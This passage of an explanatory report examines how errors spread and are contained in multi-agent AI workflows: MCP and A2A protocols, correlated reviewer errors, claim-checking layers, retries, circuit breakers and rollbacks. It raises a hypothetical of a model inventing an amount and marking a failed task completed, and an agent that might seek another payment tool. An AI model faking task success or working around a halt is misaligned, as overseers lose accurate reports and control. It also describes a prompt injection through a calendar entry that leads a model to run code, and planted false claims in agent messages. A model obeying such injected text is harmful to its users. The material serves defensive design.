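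The hint about repetition has become more important since July. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client that loses its connection while waiting for a result has to send the call again as a new request with a new number. If the bank had already paid when the connection broke, it cannot tell from the new number that the request is a repeat. The payment tool needs its own way to detect duplicates, such as a required invoice number that the bank will accept only once.

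The same version removed sessions, so a server no longer uses the connection to identify which calls belong together. When work such as a batch of payments spans several calls, the server returns an identifier that the model has to include in later calls. If the model confuses two batches, it adds a correct payment to the wrong one, even though every message is valid. The security company Akamai says the new design removes some older attacks, including session hijacking, but leaves developers to build important security boundaries themselves.

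### Who is calling?

MCP makes it optional for a server to check who is calling and what the caller may do. Where developers include authorisation, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets the rules for connections over the web. The rules build on OAuth, which lets people give one website limited access to their account on another without sharing a password. The client obtains an access token, a string that works like a temporary pass, and sends it with every request.

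A server must refuse any token issued for a different server, and it must not pass tokens on. A malicious calendar server therefore can't take a token from the payer and use it at the bank. Under the security requirements of the Model Context Protocol (2026), this protection works only if the service that issues the tokens supports tying each one to a single server.

An agent can ask for more permissions in the middle of a task. The client then requests its earlier permissions and the new ones together, so that it doesn't lose any. As a result, an agent's permissions will tend to grow during a long task, even if a user agrees to each addition. In Progent, permissions can also shrink during the task.

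Messages also carry the names of the client and the server, but each side supplies its own name and nobody verifies it. The software company Zuplo warns in a glossary against basing security decisions on these names. Even a verified identity only shows who sent a message. The payer could prove that the record of 125,000 euros came from the company's own reader, but not that the amount was correct.

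### How A2A hands over a task

In MCP, whatever lies behind a server counts as a tool. A2A is for cases where another agent, possibly in another company, takes over a whole task. The Agentic AI Foundation reduces the protocol to four objects:

- An *Agent Card* describes an agent: who it is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in.
- A *message* consists of parts, which can be text, a file, a web address or structured data.
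- A *task* is the unit of work. It has an identifier, a state and a history.
- An *artifact* is what the task produced.

Bhagwat counts eight possible states for a task. It begins as submitted and then becomes working. It can end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and it can pause while the agent waits for more input or a login.

Since version 1.0, a client can verify a digital signature on an Agent Card, according to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*. The signature shows who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the agent is good at what the card lists.

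A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so the client does not see its tools, memory or plan. This lets companies work together without revealing how their agents function, but it makes errors harder to trace. Yu and colleagues found the source of a fault by comparing each agent's input with its output, but a customer who hands a task to a remote team of five agents sees only one input and one output, and can't tell which agent went wrong.

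### A failure that stays a failure

Suppose the company's orchestrator reaches the reader agent through A2A, the reader opens PDFs with an MCP tool, and one supplier sends a damaged file.

1. The orchestrator sends a message with the file and asks for the amount. The reader returns a task identifier and the state "working".
2. The reader's model requests the extraction tool, and the client calls it.
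3. The server returns a result with `isError` set to true and the text "Page 1 is damaged. No amount found."
4. The harness adds this to the prompt. The model tries once more with another setting and gets the same error.
5. The reader sets the task's state to "failed", gives the reason in the status message and produces no artifact.
6. The orchestrator receives the state "failed" and puts the invoice in a queue for a clerk. The checker and the payer never start.

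Without a separate place for errors, the extraction tool might have returned an empty page, and the reader might have recorded the amount as 0. The next agent would have received this as an ordinary record.

The protocols make step 5 possible but don't guarantee it. After the error in step 3, the model could instead invent a plausible amount and mark the task as completed, and its messages would be just as valid. Reporting a failure is still up to the model, which is the part of the system most likely to be wrong. A developer can take that decision away from the model, for example with a rule in the harness that a reading task can end as completed only if the extraction tool has succeeded at least once.

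### What MCP requires and what it leaves open

Protocols can contain some errors by rejecting malformed messages. A language model will usually try to make sense of garbled text, which is useful in conversation but risky when making a payment. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification requires all MCP messages to follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention for writing requests and replies as named fields. A server must reject a request that lacks a required field, so this kind of error stops at the first hand-over.

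A common format also lets one gateway log and check the traffic of many agents. The July version requires web requests to carry the type of request and the tool's name in headers, which sit outside the message body. A server can also have chosen arguments copied into the headers. The gateway could then enforce a payment cap without reading the body, although the amount would have to be in whole cents because MCP doesn't allow decimal numbers in these headers. The July version also documents tracing labels, which the company could use to follow one invoice through every call. However, a gateway covers only the traffic that passes through it, and a server on the user's own computer usually exchanges messages directly with the host.

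How much of this a company gets depends on the specification's wording. "Must" marks a requirement, "should" marks a recommendation, and "may" marks an option.

| Safeguard in MCP | Who has to act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Use the JSON-RPC format | Both sides | Required |
| Check arguments before running a tool | Server | Required |
| Limit how often callers use a tool | Server | Required |
| Publish an output schema | Server | Optional |
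| Return results that fit the output schema | Server | Required if there is one |
| Check results against the output schema | Client | Recommended |
| Pass tool execution errors to the model | Client | Recommended |
| Set time limits and keep a log | Client | Recommended |
| Ask a person before sensitive operations | Client | Recommended |
| Use authorisation | Both sides | Optional |
| Refuse tokens meant for other servers | Server | Required if authorisation is in use |

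Most of the firm requirements fall on the server, which is often someone else's software. The checks that would protect a company from a faulty server, such as comparing the server's results with the server's own schema, are only recommendations to the client. A company that wants these protections has to make sure its host application includes them.

Applications use this freedom differently. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found three ways developers keep people involved: approval that blocks a call until someone agrees, lists of allowed tools, and logging. The first two can stop a wrong payment, while a log only helps someone work out afterwards what happened.

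NLIP's written rules are stricter. Ecma International's *Security profiles for Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025) makes a set of security requirements mandatory for any product that claims to conform. It does not specify how developers should implement them, so two conforming products could offer quite different protection.

### More connections and unchecked descriptions

MCP keeps servers apart, but their results all enter the model's prompt. The maintainers' post on hints describes an attack in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. The calendar server only had to deliver the entry, and the model then followed its instructions and used the other tool. The post concludes that the risk lies in the whole session, not in any single server. A common protocol makes such combinations easy to assemble, and each added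 connection gives errors, accidental or deliberate, another way to spread.

Tool descriptions are another point of attack. They enter the prompt before the model calls any tool, so whoever writes them can influence what it does. A server's owner can also change them after a company has reviewed and approved the server. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) measured such changes in a public registry of MCP servers. Among the servers with more than one version, half had changed their description, software packages or address between versions, and two in five had done so without changing any identifier. It also found 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same name. The registry keeps no versions of the tool definitions.

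Most of these changes are probably routine, such as a switch to another hosting provider, but a well-meant change can do as much damage as a malicious one. Suppose the bank's payment tool has a field called "amount" that takes cents, and an update makes it take euros. The field is still a whole number, so the schema stays the same. The payer still sends the amount in cents, 125000 for an invoice of 1,250.00 euros, and the bank pays 125,000 euros, even though no agent has misread anything and every message follows the rules.

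The host could store a copy of each tool definition that a person has approved and stop when the definition changes. This would catch the update if the new unit appeared in the description, but not if the bank changed only the software behind the tool.

The maintainers are similarly cautious about hints. A server can describe itself as read-only and still delete files, so clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what use a client could make of information it can't trust. A company can reasonably feed hints from its own servers into its policy engine, but hints from an unknown server are little more than unverified claims. The post recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee.

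### What surveys of MCP servers have found

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested MCP servers that anyone can reach over the internet. The study confirmed 640 working servers in July 2026 and examined 414 of them by sending requests and studying the responses. Of these 414, 91.8% did not use OAuth. The study also found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, including ways to insert commands into a database. Across the confirmed servers, 687 tools could run system commands without any access control.

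Because authorisation is optional, a server without it still conforms to MCP. Some of the servers may use another kind of login, and some may offer only public data. Servers without a login are also easier to test from outside, so the share without OAuth could be lower among servers in general. The 687 unprotected command tools are harder to justify, because they are unsafe however one interprets the specification.

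Padilla also found that 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days, between two rounds of measurement. He takes this as a sign that developers put servers online quickly and without a security review, though many may have been experiments. Either way, if a workflow depends on a server that disappears, calls that worked a few days earlier will fail.

A year earlier, *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 projects from six online markets and classed more than half as abandoned or of little value. Servers written in some programming languages showed promising use of software that validates inputs, the most important safeguard against malformed messages. But many projects depended on the same few software components, so a flaw in one of these would affect every server built on it.

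Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month for the official MCP software kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems probably account for many of these, so the figure is a poor measure of the number of users. One advantage of shared software is that its maintainers can fix a flaw once for everyone, but the fix only reaches servers whose operators install the update, which presumably won't happen for abandoned projects.

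These surveys count servers, flaws and changes, but none measures whether errors spread less when agents exchange named fields instead of free text. Testing this directly would mean running the same workflow with the same model and planted errors, once with each kind of message, and counting how many later agents adopted the errors. The tests of CrewAI and LangGraph by Xie and colleagues come close, but the two frameworks differ in too many other ways to attribute any difference in results to the message format. The results of Peters-Gill and colleagues concern planted instructions, not wrong numbers.

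Named fields could even make some errors harder to catch. In free text, the reader might write "125,000 euros, although the scan is blurred", which could alert the checker to a possible error. A record with fields for supplier, account and amount can't include that doubt unless its designer adds a field for it. Fixed formats will probably greatly reduce confusion over form and units but do little about misreadings, though this is a guess until someone runs the comparison.

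### NIST's initiative

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken up agent protocols through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: people can adopt agents with confidence, agents act securely for their users, and agents work together across different systems. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes industry-led standards and open protocols, with NIST holding technical meetings and looking for gaps in what exists, and NIST does not plan to write a rival protocol.

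Its first documents, from early 2026, were a request for information on the security of agents and a concept paper on how agents should prove their identity and their authority to act. Both ask for comments and set no requirements. Identity is a sensible focus because it is the area MCP leaves most to the developer. An identity standard would help the bank confirm that a request came from the company's payer, but it would not check whether the amount was correct.

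### The amount field

The invoice shows how much a better format can help. JSON, the notation MCP uses, marks decimals with a point and allows no thousands separator, so "1,250.00" is not a valid number and a schema that requires a number would reject it. The table compares several ways to record the same amount.

| How the record gives the amount | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
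| Text, "1,250.00" | Very little | A later program treats the comma as a decimal sign and pays 1.25 euros |
| A number and a currency, 1250.00 and EUR | Different readings of the separators by later agents | The reader enters 125000, or copies "1.250" from a German invoice, which JSON treats as 1.25 |
| A whole number in a field named `amount_cents`, 125000 | Confusion between euros and cents | The reader enters 1250 for an invoice that says "1,250" |
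| A number with a maximum of 10,000 | The record of 125,000 euros | The reader enters 2150 |

If the field were in cents, the reader's original mistake would have been harmless by luck, because dropping both separators from "1,250.00" gives 125000, the right number of cents. In the main currency unit, the same digits are a hundred times too high, so a field called "amount" with no unit makes that error easy to make even when every agent reads perfectly.

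Typed fields remove ambiguity once the reader has filled them in, but they can't prevent a mistake in reading the page, which is where this error began. A field with no maximum accepts 125,000 euros as a valid amount, and it has to, because some companies do receive invoices that large.

An MCP result can include a link to a file, and an A2A message can contain the file itself. The reader could therefore pass on the invoice with the amount, giving the checker the evidence it lacked. Neither protocol requires this, and the checker would still have to open the file and compare it with the amount.

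## Can checks between agents catch errors before they travel?

Suppose the reader agent now passes on the scanned invoice with the amount. Before the payer acts, the checker could have a second model read the scan and then compare the two amounts. It could also ignore the scan and look up the purchase order, which records what the company agreed to pay. The purchase order usually provides much more information.

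### A second opinion or outside evidence

A purchase order is outside evidence, like a software test result or a database entry. It is valuable because it was created separately from the invoice. Someone at the company entered 1,250 euros when placing the order, before the supplier wrote the invoice, so a blurred scan can't change that figure. A second model would have to read the same scan and was probably trained on similar material, so whatever misled the first model could easily mislead it too.

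Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of errors. If they miss the same errors, both miss 10%, and the second reviewer adds expense without catching any more errors. In general, if each reviewer misses a share p of errors, both miss p² + ρ·p(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 in the first case, 1 in the second).

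### How often models make the same mistake

Different models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

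Some of this agreement arises because any model is prone to certain wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* and still found more shared errors among 38 models than chance would produce. The cause matters little to a company choosing a reviewer, because the reviewer approves the error either way.

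Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models as judges picking the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The table applies some of the measured correlations to the example of two reviewers who each miss 10%.

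| Pair of reviewers | Correlation between errors | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | 0 | 1% |
| A leading model and a small open-weight model | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Two small open-weight judges, on average | 0.21 | 2.9% |
| Two of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Reviewers with identical misses | 1 | 10% |

Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) is less attractive than it looks in this table, because the small models in the study were wrong about a third of the time, not 10%. At the error rates Hossain and colleagues measured, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong in about 5% of cases, roughly the same as two leading models. The small model would also raise many more false objections.

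A larger panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

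Majority voting can do worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the other models often outvoted it.

A payment workflow can stop whenever reviewers disagree and ask a clerk to decide which answer is right. This catches every error that at least one reviewer notices, but the false alarms add up. If two reviewers each object to 2% of correct invoices, the clerk might have to check up to 4% of them. With 15 reviewers, a large share of invoices would probably draw at least one objection.

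It isn't clear how to find a reviewer whose errors differ from those of the agent it checks. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, judges from different companies were about as strongly correlated as three of Google's Gemini models were with one another. Tieman and Markou found that comparing the meaning of two models' answers did not help either, but that comparing their wording, using file-compression software, was a better guide. Pairs with the least wording in common had about half as many excess shared errors as pairs with the most. This is only a correlation across ordinary test questions, and nobody has yet shown that choosing reviewers this way makes a workflow safer.

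### Reviewer agents

A reviewer agent reads another agent's work and sends it back if something seems wrong. In the experiments with the outdated notice, the reviewers had no evidence against the notice and failed to stop it. The later agents in *Hallucination Cascade* rewrite an answer without consulting any new source, so their rewriting isn't a check either.

*COCO* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the reviewer more independent by running it on a different kind of model. The reviewer runs alongside the workflow without holding it up. If it reports an agent's mistake with high confidence, the system restores the state from before that agent's step. The agent then retries once, with its failed output and a diagnosis of the problem in its prompt.

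Liang and colleagues report an average improvement of 6.5% on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, coding and sentence writing. This gain comes from the whole design, so it doesn't show how much the different model contributed. The tests also involved no actions with lasting effects. Because the reviewer runs in parallel, later agents can start work before it has finished. If it then finds an error, a draft report can be redone with some wasted computation, but the invoice company might already have sent the payment. To prevent this, the payer would have to wait for the reviewer's result, losing the speed advantage.

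### Checking messages one claim at a time

Xie and colleagues built a layer of software that sits between the agents and checks every message on its way. It doesn't change which agents talk to one another. It works as follows:

1. The layer splits a message into single claims, such as "the supplier is on file" and "the amount is 125,000 euros".
2. It compares each claim with a record of claims that it has already confirmed. It labels a claim green if it follows from the record, red if it contradicts the record, and yellow if neither is true.
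3. Green claims pass. For yellow claims, the layer may look up outside evidence and have a language model judge the claim against it. The claim then turns green or red, or stays yellow if the evidence doesn't settle the matter.
4. If any claim is red, the layer holds back the whole message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it.
5. The sender gets a limited number of attempts. After that, the layer deletes any claim that is still red and forwards any that is still yellow with a high-risk tag, so that the workflow doesn't get stuck.

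The layer has three settings, which differ in how they treat yellow claims. *Speed* tags them as uncertain and forwards them. *Balanced* verifies only those from influential agents, such as one that summarises or decides, and *Strict* verifies all of them.

To test the layer, Xie and colleagues ran it in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph against the plain and authoritative-sounding claims from their attack experiments. The tasks covered data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge. They compared the layer with three other defences:

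- *self-review*, in which each agent rereads and revises its message before sending it;
- *AGrail*, a guardrail that checks whole messages and replaces unsafe ones with a placeholder;
- a *control-flow guard*, which checks whether one agent may hand over to another but not what the message claims.

The table gives averages over all tasks, frameworks and wordings. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and they largely determine the cost.

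| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Final result also usable | Tokens per usable, uninfected result | Time per usable, uninfected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message layer, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Message layer, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Message layer, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 s |
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 s |
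| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 s |

In every setting of the message layer, at least 89% of runs ended without the false claim in the final product. AGrail and the control-flow guard also kept out most false claims, but usually by disrupting the work so much that the result was useless. Xie and colleagues had to adapt these two safeguards to the task, so the results may not reflect how well they work elsewhere. Self-review stopped only about 6% of the authoritative-sounding claims, presumably because an agent that accepted a claim when writing the message still accepted it when rereading.

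Some kinds of claim got through more often than average. In LangGraph, the Speed setting kept out only 58.3% of the claims that posed as company policy, and even Strict kept out only 76.7% of those that posed as security advice. Moving from Speed to Strict improves the average by five percentage points but needs 2.7 times as many tokens. The improvement would not justify the extra tokens for summarising articles, but it probably would for bank payments.

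Most of the protection depends on the layer's power to block a message. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but removed the blocking, only 3.1% of runs ended without the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence at all. A warning that agents can ignore therefore seems to do almost nothing. Splitting messages into claims also helped. Without it, 40% of runs ended without the false claim, though this figure varied widely between runs.

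The comparison with the record can itself introduce errors. Xie and colleagues made this comparison with a small language model, which they tested on claims that people had labelled. It wrongly marked 2.3% of the unsupported claims as green, while the larger GPT-4o mini did so for 20.5%. The percentages suggest a test set of only about 50 claims, so the true rates could be quite different.

In the invoice workflow, the record would contain nothing about the amount when the reader's message arrived, so the claim "the amount is 125,000 euros" would be yellow. Speed would forward it with a tag. Balanced would probably do the same, because the reader neither summarises nor decides. Strict would look for evidence, but could find the error only if the company had connected the layer to its purchasing system.

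Even a confirmed claim that the order was for 1,250 euros might not turn the amount red, because it doesn't logically contradict an invoice for 125,000 euros. A supplier can send a wrong bill. The company would still need the rule that a payment must match its order.

### Voting on every small step

Another approach is to ask a model the same small question several times and choose the answer by vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used this method to complete more than a million steps in a row without a mistake (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025).

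The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini covered one move. The prompt contained a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model had to return the next move and the new position. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. It accepted an answer once that answer had three more votes than any other.

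If the model is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes, the first answer to lead by k votes is correct with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). At p = 0.99, requiring a lead of three leaves about one error in a million steps, so the chance of completing a million steps without an error is only 36%. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to 99%.

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote reduces the error rate about 99-fold, so the required lead only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. The total cost for s steps grows in proportion to s·ln s, so doubling the length of a million-step task multiplies its cost by about 2.1. If each call handles several steps, the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per call, because two votes then match only if the whole sequence is the same.

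This method needs a task that can be divided into small steps, each with everything it requires in a short prompt. The system must also tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for a move in a puzzle or the amount on an invoice but hard for the notifier's email, which the model could word correctly in thousands of ways. Finally, the right answer has to be more likely than any wrong one at every step, and the model must have a real chance of answering differently when the question is repeated.

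Meyerson and colleagues checked this last condition and found it mostly but not entirely true. In two trial runs on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, however, when the system accepted long or badly formatted answers, more steps than expected got wrong answers in both of their first two votes. Discarding such answers reduced the problem, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question between votes to make the errors more independent.

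*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes this kind of voting, which it calls random redundancy, from a deterministic check. A short conventional program could have checked every move in the puzzle with certainty. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that code can solve the puzzle and chose it to study reliability over long tasks, so their result provides little evidence about work where nobody can write down the rules.

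### The blurred scan

Reading an amount from an invoice meets most of the conditions for voting, and a vote would correct many random errors. If the model reads a clear invoice correctly 99% of the time, and an answer needs a lead of three votes to be accepted, the model would almost never record a wrong amount.

On a blurred scan, the same vote can make a wrong answer more likely. If the blur hides the decimal point, the model might answer 125,000 euros 70% of the time and the correct 1,250 euros 30% of the time. Under the voting rule, the wrong amount then wins with probability 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93%, compared with 70% for a single reading. The company would also have more confidence in the result, because several readings agreed.

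A reviewer from another company might do better, though the studies of shared errors give little reason to count on it. Suppose it repeats the reader's mistake on 60% of misread scans, and that 10% of invoices, such as electricity bills, have no purchase order, for reasons unrelated to scan quality. Comparing the amount with the order would then miss 10% of the errors, and using both checks would miss 6%. Most of the benefit comes from the purchase order. The company can catch many of the remaining errors by sending every invoice without an order to a clerk.

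Some correct invoices will fail the comparison because suppliers deliver orders in parts or add agreed delivery charges. A small tolerance would let ordinary differences through, but someone has to decide how much difference to allow.

The order also has to be independent in practice. If the reader takes the order number from the blurred scan, it could misread that too and lead the checker to the wrong order. If the company lets an agent write its purchase orders from suppliers' scanned quotes, the same model could drop the decimal point in both the order and the invoice, and the two would then match at 125,000 euros.

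## How can a failing workflow be stopped and undone?

Some errors will pass every check, and some services will fail mid-task. The company then has to stop the workflow before the damage grows and repair what it can. Agents usually retry after a failure, which can make the workflow harder to stop and the damage harder to repair.

### How one request becomes 64

Suppose the bank's system stops responding. Three layers of software sit between the payer agent's model and the bank: the harness, a gateway and the library that contacts the bank. Each layer tries a request up to four times, including three retries. The library makes up to four attempts for every request from the gateway, which makes up to four for every request from the harness, so one payment request can reach the bank 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times. If the model sees the final error and requests the payment three more times, the total can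 reach 256.

Retries are still useful. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* calculates that a single retry raises a service's apparent availability from 99% to 99.99%. The figure assumes the two attempts fail independently, which is reasonable for a brief network fault but not for an overloaded server.

If each attempt fails independently with probability f, the three layers together send an average of (1 − f⁶⁴) / (1 − f) requests. The table compares this with a cap of three attempts in total.

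| Share of attempts that fail | Average requests, three layers of four attempts | Average requests, three attempts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 64 | 3 |

Retries add the most load when a service is least able to handle it, and almost none when it is healthy. The extra load can then raise the failure rate further. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* uses the term "cascading failure" for this kind of feedback, as when one server fails from overload and its work moves to the others, making them more likely to fail too.

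Retries by the model are also expensive because each one sends the whole conversation back to the model, as Velida points out in *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents*. Velida describes a hobby project, an agent that answers questions about health data, whose settings illustrate the usual limits.

A *time limit* stops the agent from waiting forever. The software package in Velida's project allows 10 seconds for each attempt and 30 seconds for the whole request. Four slow attempts would take 40 seconds, so the overall limit cuts off the last one. A timeout means only that no answer arrived, so the bank may still have made the payment.

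*Growing delays* between retries give the service time to recover. The software might wait one second before the first retry, then two, then four. It should also vary each delay at random, so that 300 payments that failed together are not all retried at the same moment.

A *total retry budget* prevents retries from multiplying across layers. A blog post on tianpan.co (2026) recommends at most two or three retries per operation, counted across all layers. If the library retries, the gateway and the agent loop should not. The budget is harder to enforce on a model, which may reword its request so that it looks new. The harness can count attempts by invoice number instead of comparing the wording.

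### The three states of a circuit breaker

A retry budget applies to one request. If 300 invoices are waiting, each will still use up its own budget on a bank that is down. A circuit breaker stops this by keeping track of failures across requests. It has three states:

- *Closed*: calls go through, and the breaker counts failures. The name comes from electrical circuits, where current flows through a closed switch.
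- *Open*: after too many failures, the breaker refuses every call immediately, without contacting the service.
- *Half-open*: after a pause, the breaker lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed, it closes, and if they fail, it opens again.

In Velida's project, the breaker opens when 10% of calls fail within 30 seconds. If the payer made 200 calls in that time, 20 failures would open it. A company that pays one invoice a minute would need a different rule, because a single failure would be 100% of the calls in the window. Many breakers also require a minimum number of calls before they can open.

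The agent needs a clear message when the breaker is open. Velida's tools return a short structured error, so the model can report that the data is unavailable and move on. For payments, it would be safer for the harness to end the task and queue the invoice, because an agent that keeps trying to finish might find another payment tool.

### A wrong answer counts as a success

An ordinary breaker counts the reader agent's reply of 125,000 euros as a success because it arrived without a timeout or error code and in the right format. The reader could misread every invoice for a week, and the breaker would still record a failure rate of zero.

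A circuit breaker that trips on wrong answers needs other signals. The thresholds below are illustrations, and a company would have to set its own from past invoices.

| Trigger | Example rule for pausing payments | Effect on the payment of 125,000 euros | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed checks | 5 of the last 50 invoices don't match their purchase orders | Doesn't pause for one error | Several suppliers deliver orders in parts |
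| Unusual spending | A payment is over ten times the supplier's usual amount | Pauses | A genuine large order |
| Repeated actions | An agent makes the same call three times | Doesn't pause | An agent keeps asking a slow service for its status |
| Disagreement | Two readings of an invoice give different amounts | Pauses only if the second reading differs | One reading includes tax and the other doesn't |

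A check that compares an invoice with its order can hold that one payment, while the breaker stops the other payments too when it detects a pattern of failed comparisons. If 2% of correct invoices normally fail the comparison, the chance that at least 5 in a batch of 50 fail is about 0.3%. If a supplier's new layout causes the invoice reader to misread 20% of invoices, and the comparison detects every error, that chance rises to about 99%.

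The half-open state also needs a change. The company could test the reader on old invoices whose amounts it already knows, rather than on a few new ones. The reader could misread new invoices and still return valid records, so a test on them would prove little.

### OWASP's advice on cascading failures

OWASP lists cascading failures as ASI08 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Sotiropoulos, one of the list's leaders, emphasises in his slides *Agentic Security* (2026) that a chain of automatic actions can amplify the harm from a single fault. In his example, an agent mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack. Other security agents accept the alert and shut systems down, causing an outage even though nobody attacked. A circuit breaker that trips on wrong answers has a similar weakness, since a false alarm could stop every payment.

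OWASP's entry has ten guidelines, which Velida goes through one by one. Among other things, they advise developers to:

- assume that models, tools and outside sources will fail;
- isolate agents and limit their access;
- issue short-lived credentials for each run, and check high-impact tool calls against written rules;
- separate planning from execution with an external policy engine;
- put automatic or human checks in front of high-risk outputs before they reach other agents;
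- watch for fast-spreading commands, and slow or pause the system when something looks abnormal.

*OWASP ASI08*, a summary by PointGuard AI, which sells such controls, also calls for circuit breakers between the planning and acting parts of a system, and for logs that reveal tampering.

This is expert advice, and OWASP's authority isn't evidence of how well any one measure works. In its launch post, OWASP names a real incident for six of the ten risks, but not for cascading failures. Velida's hobby project shows how a developer might follow the guidelines, but one such project isn't enough to establish how many failures they prevent.

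### Stopping a running workflow

Stopping the agent that made the mistake isn't enough. By the time someone notices the reader's error, its record may be with the payer, and other false records may be waiting behind it. Telling the agents to stop is also unreliable, because they may not all receive the message, and the models may not follow it. A safer procedure works from outside the models:

1. The gateway refuses every new call that would change something, whichever agent in the workflow makes it. Calls that only read can continue, because investigators will need them.
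2. The operator lists the calls that have started but not returned, and asks the bank what happened to each one. Killing the payer's process would not cancel a request the bank had already received.
3. The operator cancels queued tasks and any payments that the bank has not yet released.
4. The operator saves the logs and then shuts down the agents.

Stopping a workflow early can save time and tokens as well as prevent harm. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that groups an agent's tool calls into transactions and can accept or reject each transaction as a unit. When it rejected risky transactions automatically, the average task time fell from 25.55 to 23.64 seconds, because the agent never reached the later steps. Token use fell by about 24% to 28%, depending on the mode. But the transaction controls took 22% to 23% of the measured running time, and ending a task early helps only if the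 task was dangerous.

### Checkpoints

Once the workflow has stopped, the simplest repair is to return to a checkpoint, a saved state from before the error. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark that places agents in a task just after a mistake, illustrates how much a checkpoint must contain. It saves the environment's state, the history the agent could see, the task, the tool settings and the procedure for restoring them. Before the agent continues, software checks that the restored tool outputs, database values and hashes (short codes that change when the data changes) match the saved ones.

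Restoring only part of this can bring the error back. If the company restores its files but not the reader's prompt, the prompt still contains 125,000. If it restores both, the reader has no record of its mistake and may repeat it. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's context and environment together, and adds a memory of what went wrong in earlier attempts.

The most recent checkpoint may also be the wrong one to restore. A checkpoint saved just after the checker's approval would contain both the false amount and the approval. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) argues that software should judge whether a saved state is valid before returning to it, and should score that choice separately from the final result. Resuming from a rejected state is the wrong choice even if the agent happens to repair it.

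Going further back can also erase records that should be kept. If the payer has paid 50 invoices and got one amount wrong, restoring the whole batch would remove the record of 49 correct payments that the bank has already made. *DART* (2026) looks for a restore point that repairs the failed part without invalidating later work that has to stand. It allowed no unsafe rollbacks in a test with LangGraph or in an audit covering five fields. But it needs a workflow with explicit steps and boundaries, so it would suit the invoice agents better than a coding agent that chooses its own steps.

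### Request identifiers

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo what an agent has already done in the outside world. Suppose a payment agent sends a payment, crashes and restarts from a checkpoint saved a moment earlier. Its restored history shows no payment, so it pays again. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over time, restoring a checkpoint could also bring back a revoked permission. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any way to roll back.

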